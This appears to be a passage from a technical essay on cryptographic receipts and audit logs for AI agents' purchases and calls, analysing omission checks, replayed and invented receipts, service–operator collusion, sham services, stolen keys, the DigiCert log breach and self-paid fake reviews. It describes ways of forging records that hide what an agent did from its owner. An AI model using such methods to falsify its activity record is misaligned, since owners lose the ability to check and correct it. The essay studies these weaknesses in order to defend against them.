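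Browsers also **check whether logs contain the certificates for which they issued SCTs**. Google's Chrome checks a small random sample of the SCTs that websites send it. For most users, it sends Google only the beginning of a hash, gets back the matching entries Google has seen in the logs, and reveals more only if its own entry is not among them. A log's operator cannot predict which SCTs Chrome will check, so it risks being caught if it hides even a few certificates.

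With agent receipts, the hotel holds the log's reply, so the owner has nothing to check. Hotels could put the inclusion proof in the confirmation email they already send to guests. An owner's software could then search the log by token reference to see whether the receipt appears. If thousands of owners did this, selective omission would be hard to hide, but only for receipts that hotels had published.

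### A list fixed in advance

To notice a missing receipt, the owner needs to know which receipts should exist. *ClaimReceipt* (Zhu and Chang, 2026) tested this with a list that nobody could change after the work began. The paper is about evaluating AI agents, where a company could run an experiment 30 times and report only the runs it liked. Its receipts come from the platform that runs the experiment, not from a counterparty, but the problem of omission is the same.

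In the simulation, a seller run by a small language model made offers to 15 hotel customers, once with safeguards on the agent and once without, for a total of 30 assignments. Zhu and Chang signed a list of all 30 and had outside timestamping services record its hash. Five milliseconds after the last timestamp came back, they issued the first of 30 signed tickets, one for each assignment. Each run ended in a signed receipt containing the hash of the previous receipt. Twenty-four runs ended with an accepted offer and six with a rejection, and the rejections needed receipts too.

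With all 30 receipts, the checking software passed the experiment for coverage, meaning that the records matched the list. Zhu and Chang then removed the last receipt. The remaining 29 still formed a valid chain with valid signatures, so a check of the chain alone would have found nothing wrong. Comparing them with the list, the software returned "inconclusive" for coverage. It did not support any claim about the overall results, but it still confirmed that the two versions of the experiment had followed the same procedure.

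The right verdict is "inconclusive," because the list doesn't show whether the 30th run failed or someone disliked its result and withheld the receipt. It does show which assignment has no receipt, so there is someone to ask about it.

The extra work added 0.021% to the language model's running time and about 10 kilobytes of storage per transaction. The test was small, and Zhu and Chang created the omission themselves. One operator also held the keys for every role, so the people who signed the list could have signed a different one, and the list covers only what someone put on it. Zhu and Chang acknowledge that no system of receipts can detect a transaction that never reached the party issuing the tickets, and their software attaches that warning to every passing result.

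An owner can use the same method when the work is known beforehand. Suppose a company asks its agent to pay 30 suppliers. The company signs and timestamps the list, then expects 30 receipts from the payment processor, some of which may be signed refusals. If only 29 arrive, the company can see which supplier's receipt is missing and call that supplier. AP2 applies the idea to a single purchase by requiring the agent to hold a rejection receipt before it presents another open mandate.

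For most tasks, such as planning a holiday, nobody knows in advance how many services the agent will call. A token issuer outside the operator's control could instead give the agent a fixed supply of numbered tokens, each good for one request. At the end, every token would need either a receipt or a cancellation by the issuer, and the operator would have to explain any that had neither. This works only where services require a token. An agent that booked the $480 room through the hotel's ordinary website, which needs only a card number, would return all its tokens unused and pass the check.

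## False receipts

A false receipt has a valid signature and untrue content. It passes every check an owner can run with a public key, so the owner can detect the falsehood only by comparing the receipt with other evidence.

An operator whose agent ignored the $300 limit might want a false receipt as an excuse, such as a signed statement that no cheaper room was free. A company that charges by the call might want receipts for calls nobody made, and a new seller might want a few hundred to make itself look busy and trusted. Someone who stole a hotel's signing key could supply false receipts on request, or use them to discredit the hotel.

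### Invented and repeated requests

Once an agent has made one genuine call to a service, the service can sign receipts for calls that never happened, because the agent's token contains all it needs to address receipts to the owner. Suppose a data company charges one cent a call and bills monthly. The agent makes 10,000 calls, but the company signs 12,000 receipts and bills $120 instead of $100. All 12,000 receipts pass the owner's checks.

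The easiest way to invent a call is to repeat a real one. Figuera calls this service replay: the service encrypts and signs the record of an old call again. Encryption uses fresh randomness each time, so the new envelope is not an exact copy that a program could simply discard. Sello therefore has the owner treat two receipts as one event if they match on six values:

- the identifier of the service's key
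- the token reference
- the timestamp, cut to the second
- the action type
- the hash of the request
- the hash of the reply

However, the service writes the timestamp. If it issues a second receipt for a call made at 14:02:07 and dates it 14:02:08, the owner counts two calls. The rule catches a background job that submits the same receipt twice, but not a service that deliberately changes the timestamp.

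The rule can also undercount calls. If an agent sends the same query twice within a second and gets the same answer, the owner will count the two calls as one, and an honest company paid by the call would lose a cent. The list also leaves out the status field, so if a service signed "error" and then "success" for the same call in the same second, the owner would have one event with two outcomes.

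A hotel gains less from repeating a receipt, because its reply normally contains a booking number. A second receipt with the same reply hash points to the same booking.

If each receipt must include the agent's signed request, a company can't invent a call, but it can still attach the same request to a second receipt. Each request therefore also needs a number that the agent never reuses. Sello's receipt has optional fields that could hold this number, but the service decides what goes in them, so an owner who wanted the protection would have to reject receipts without the number.

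Otherwise the owner can compare the receipts with the operator's trace, which Figuera suggests as a future extension. An honest operator's trace would show 10,000 calls against the company's 12,000. The owner still couldn't be sure who is wrong, because a hijacked agent could have made 2,000 extra calls and left them out of the trace, but would know which calls to question before paying.

### When the service and the operator collude

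If the operator helps the service lie, the trace and the receipt will match. Signed requests won't help either, since the operator usually controls the agent's key. Figuera concedes that a single receipt cannot expose this and relies on several witnesses. A real action that involves several services leaves a receipt at each of them, so a receipt is suspicious if none of the other services the action would have involved recorded it. Figuera describes this check as an extra layer of defence, not a cryptographic guarantee.

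The argument works for some lies about the hotel booking. Suppose the hotel pays the operator a commission for steering guests to its non-refundable rooms, and the two agree to give the same false account.

| False statement by the hotel and the operator | What others have on record | Would the owner find out? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent booked and prepaid a room, when it booked nothing | The processor and the owner's bank have no charge | Yes |
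| The room cost $290 | The processor and the bank have a charge of $480 | Yes |
| The agent booked at 09:00, before the owner withdrew the instruction | The charge is timed at 14:02 | Probably |
| The hotel showed the agent the cancellation terms before it paid | Nothing | No |
| No refundable room was free that day | Nothing, unless another guest booked one | No |

The other witnesses saw the money, so they can contradict lies about it. But the owner is disputing the terms, which only the hotel and the agent saw. The first three rows work even if the processor issues no receipts, because an ordinary card statement has the same information.

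The argument fails altogether for an action that involves only one service. Suppose an online storage company loses an owner's folder through its own fault, then signs a receipt stating that the agent asked it to delete the folder at 14:02. A deletion involves no other service, so the owner wouldn't expect a second receipt. The company can tell this lie without the operator's help. If the operator goes along with it, the owner has two matching accounts and nothing to compare them with. Distrusting every receipt that stands alone would mean distrusting the receipts for nearly every database query, file deletion and message.

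A count of several witnesses can still be misleading. The operator chooses which services its agent calls, so if one hotel in a hundred would collude, the operator can pick that one. A hotel, its booking system and its payment page may also belong to the same company, in which case their three receipts come from one witness.

### Sham services

An operator that can't find a dishonest hotel to help it could create fake ones. Suppose the owner asks for the cheapest room, and the operator earns a commission on one that costs $480. The operator registers four domains, gives each a signing key and calls them hotels. Its agent asks each for a price, and each signs a receipt for a quote above $500. With the receipt for the $480 room, the log contains five receipts from five services, which appear to show that the agent shopped around. A test that gives higher scores for more witnesses would rate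 this record highly.

Sello's threat model assumes that the attacker does not hold the signing keys of legitimate services. Whether a service is legitimate depends on the registry that matches keys to names, so whoever controls admission to the registry controls what counts as evidence. In version 0.1, the operator of one signed file has this control.

Figuera expects to replace the file with something like Fulcio, which issues signing certificates to people and programs that log in with an existing account. The alternatives are to publish keys in the internet's domain name system or to set up certificate authorities for services. All of these would show that a key belongs to a certain name, but not that the name belongs to a real hotel or that the operator doesn't own it. The key file that x402 sellers put on their own websites has the same limit, since an operator can register a new domain,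 typically for about $10 a year.

Open registries also fill up with entries that mean very little. ERC-8004 is a standard that lets anyone list an AI agent on a blockchain and leave feedback about other agents. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) found more than 170,000 agents registered on three blockchains between the standard's launch in January 2026 and mid-May. Only 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid registration file that listed a service address.

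The main catalogue of x402 sellers is similar. Ling and colleagues found 25,163 listings for Base in June 2026, but these led to only 811 payment addresses, two of which accounted for 77% of the listings. When they contacted the 910 web hosts behind the listings, 474 answered with a live request for payment.

It may be that few of these entries are fraudulent, since Xiong and colleagues point out that people may legitimately reserve an identity before they use it. But a listing costs almost nothing, so it is poor evidence that a service exists, and even poorer evidence that the service is independent of the operator.

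A registry that checked company records before admitting anyone would keep out most shams. It would also be slower and more expensive to join, and its operator would have the power to exclude a competitor. Some owners can keep their own list instead. A company whose agent pays 30 known suppliers can ignore receipts from anyone else. Someone planning a holiday has no such list, but could check that each hotel appears somewhere the operator doesn't control, such as a tourist board's directory.

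### A true receipt for the wrong agent

A receipt can also mislead when the hotel is honest. A Sello receipt identifies the agent by the hash of its token, and the hotel can't tell whether the caller stole the token. Every service the agent calls receives a copy of the token, so a dishonest restaurant could use its copy to book a room at the hotel, unless the issuer had limited the token to one service. The hotel would truthfully sign a receipt stating that the holder of the token booked a room for $480, and the owner would wrongly conclude that the agent had booked it.

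DPoP, a standard that ties a token to a signing key, would prevent this because a thief with only the token could not sign the requests. Sello does not require DPoP, but a token issuer could use both. The hotel would also need to keep the caller's signature, or an arbitrator would have to trust the hotel's claim that it checked the signature.

In x402 the buyer's wallet signs each payment, so a thief would need the wallet's key to create misleading receipts, and would more likely use it to empty the wallet.

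An owner who regrets a booking could also falsely claim that someone stole the token, and the hotel could not disprove this from the receipt. An arbitrator would want to know whether the owner reported the theft at once or only after free cancellation ended.

### Stolen signing keys and backdated receipts

Anyone who steals the hotel's signing key can sign receipts in its name. The thief also needs the owner's encryption key to produce a Sello receipt that the owner would accept, but someone who broke into the hotel's server would probably find tokens there that contain that key.

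When a hotel discovers that its signing key was stolen, it revokes the key by announcing that signatures made after a certain time are invalid. The thief could backdate a receipt, so Sello has owners judge it by the time the log accepted it.

Suppose the thief takes the key at 09:00 on 3 March. The hotel notices a week later, and the registry lists the key as revoked from 17:00 on 10 March. On 12 March the thief signs a receipt and dates it 1 March. The owner rejects it because the log accepted it on 12 March, after the revocation.

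But if the thief had signed a false receipt on 5 March, it would remain valid permanently, because the log's time is earlier than the revocation. So would anything else the thief logged in the seven days and eight hours between the theft and the revocation time. Figuera accepts this gap and argues that closing it would require a new key for every call, which has its own drawbacks.

The hotel could ask the registry to move the revocation time back to 09:00 on 3 March. The thief's receipts would then fail, but so would every genuine receipt from that week. A guest who booked on 5 March could no longer rely on the hotel's signature in a dispute. A dishonest hotel could also void any receipt it regretted by claiming that someone had stolen its key the day before the receipt was signed. Sello's rule does not limit how far back a revocation can be dated. A registry could reduce this abuse by recording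 when it received each revocation as well as when the revocation takes effect. An arbitrator could then see if the hotel reported the theft only after the guest complained.

One smaller problem is that owners may refresh their copy of the registry only once a day, so for up to 24 hours they might accept a receipt the hotel has disowned. Another is that the owner will reject an honest receipt if the hotel signs it at 16:59 but the log accepts it at 17:01. The hotel can fix that by signing again with its new key.

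The rule also relies on the log's operator to assign the right time. To avoid this, an owner could accept a receipt signed with a revoked key only if the receipt appears in a root that the witnesses countersigned before the revocation.

### The DigiCert log key

Something similar happened in May 2020, when attackers used a flaw in Salt, a program for managing servers, to break into one of the certificate logs run by DigiCert, a large certificate authority. Böck (2020), in *Private key of DigiCert Certificate Transparency log compromised*, describes the break-in as part of a wave of attacks that used the same flaw.

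DigiCert's Jeremy Rowley reported the compromise to other log operators and browser makers the next day. *CT2 Log Compromised via Salt Vulnerability* (Rowley, 2020) says the attackers could have requested the log's signing key from the Salt server. Rowley doubted they had, since they made no attempt to hide and seemed interested in running other programs on the machines. But DigiCert had no proof either way, so Rowley treated the key as stolen. A thief with the key could sign SCTs for certificates the log had never seen and backdate them as far as they liked.

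Rowley proposed that browsers distrust everything after the last signed root known to be good, timestamped 17:00:02 on 2 May, about two hours before the break-in. Any SCT issued later had no matching entry in a tree that DigiCert had signed before the attack. Like Sello's rule, the proposal judges a signature by what the log had recorded before the theft and ignores the date the signer wrote. Figuera presents using the log's time for revocation as new, but similar methods already existed. Windows can accept a program signed with a certificate that has since been revoked if an independent timestamp shows that the signature was made before the revocation.

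Google's Chrome team announced a later cut-off in *Upcoming Retirement of DigiCert Log Server 2* (O'Brien, 2020). SCTs from the log would continue to count in existing certificates if their timestamps were no later than 00:00:40 UTC on 4 May, when the log stopped accepting entries. By Rowley's account, that was about 22 hours after the break-in. Chrome also relied on the timestamp in the SCT itself, which a thief could have falsified.

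When someone in the discussion asked about the gap, O'Brien replied that an earlier date would have given Chrome's users no extra protection. Chrome required at least two SCTs from different logs for each certificate of this kind, so that one bad log could do little harm. Every certificate that relied on an SCT from the DigiCert log also had one from a log that Chrome still trusted. An earlier cut-off would have changed the rules after the fact for certificate authorities and websites that had done nothing wrong. Removing the log entirely would have made Chrome reject millions of certificates.

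Agent receipts have no equivalent of the second SCT, because only the hotel can sign for what it did. Publishing each receipt in two logs would protect owners if someone stole a log's key, but not if someone stole the hotel's. The nearest substitute is evidence from another party involved in the same event, such as the agent's signature on the request or the processor's record of the payment. If owners required both the signature and the payment record, a thief with only the hotel's key could not fake a paid booking.

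### What a forged reputation costs

The "Verified Purchase" label that x402's documentation proposes for reviews would show only that somebody paid, and that could be the seller.

Suppose a service sells data at $0.001 a call. It uses a second wallet to pay itself for 1,000 calls, so it gets its $1 back and loses only the fees. Its server signs 1,000 receipts, and each one records its payment accurately.

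The fees can be higher than the price. Based on Ling and colleagues' main estimate of what Base charges to process x402 payments, the fees for the 1,000 calls would be about $2.60, or a little over $1 using their lower estimate. The facilitator normally covers this charge, though, so the seller might pay nothing.

Ling and colleagues examined 136.7 million x402 payments on Base between September 2025 and June 2026, worth $44.1 million in total. They sorted them by where the money went:

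| Destination of the money | Share of payments | Share of value |
|---|---|---|
| Back to the same wallet, or around a closed group of wallets | 21.2% | 54.1% |
| Within a group of linked wallets that was not completely closed | 63.8% | 16.8% |
| Outside any group they could identify | 15.0% | 29.1% |

Three wallets made most of the payments in the first row. They paid themselves 27.1 million times in November 2025 and then all stopped within the same two seconds. The largest operator in the second row made 31.6 million payments into one account, and 98% of the money went back to the wallet that had funded the buyers. The operator's net cost was $6,917, or about 22 cents for every 1,000 payments.

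Ling and colleagues studied payments, not receipts, and make no claim about anyone's intentions. The pattern in the second row could come from genuine use if a company holds wallets for its customers. But sellers have a motive to pay themselves, because public directories rank services by number of payments.

A small fee might discourage much of this. On 1 January 2026 the largest facilitator began charging for each payment, and the daily total dropped by about 684,000, the start of the largest sustained fall in the data. Some operators were also winding down their activity that month, and Ling and colleagues could not separate the two causes.

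Online shops have long had fake "verified" purchases. Sellers on Amazon have recruited buyers through social media groups and refunded the price after a five-star review. The purchases were real, so the reviews were labeled as verified, but the seller had to ship a product and pay Amazon's commission each time. The hotel would have similar costs if it booked its own rooms. If card fees were 2%, each false stay at $480 would cost $9.60, so 100 of them would cost $960 and leave 100 rooms that the hotel could not sell. A receipt for a hotel stay is therefore much better evidence of a real customer than a receipt for a data query.

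ERC-8004 accepts reviews of agents without a purchase. The standard stops an agent's owner from rating that agent, but Xiong and colleagues point out that the owner can get around this with a new wallet. Depending on the blockchain, 98.7% to 100% of the feedback had neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. They traced who had first put money into each reviewer's wallet, and used shared funding to flag 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base as probably coordinated. Removing the flagged feedback would leave 86.8% of the rated agents on Base with no valid feedback.

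These shares may be too high, because shared funding does not prove cheating. As Ling and colleagues point out, a company may fund many customers' agents from one account. But the largest groups also left the same scores and labels on one agent after another, which is hard to explain as independent opinion.

Xiong and colleagues calculate that the median agent on Base needed only one more perfect review to raise its average rating above 90. That review would cost $0.0027, while the median agent had received $0.70 in x402 payments. They recommend that every review refer to a settled payment or a confirmed task, which would eliminate nearly all the present feedback but do little to stop a determined forger. Adding the blockchain's charge for a self-payment would raise the cost of a false review to about half a cent, still less than 1% of the $0.70.

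Their other proposals would do more. One would limit the total influence of all reviewers funded from the same source. Another would require a deposit that the reviewer loses if someone successfully disputes the review, with larger deposits for reviews that carry more weight.

Ling and colleagues rely most on tracing where the money goes after a sale. A genuine seller spends its income elsewhere, while a forger sends it back to the wallets that will make the next purchases. Timing is another clue. Payments to advertised services mostly followed a daily rhythm, whereas payments in the self-paying groups continued at a nearly constant rate day and night. A forger could easily copy the daily rhythm. Hiding where the money goes takes a little more effort, but passing it through an exchange would probably be enough, because Ling and colleagues do not trace funds through exchanges.
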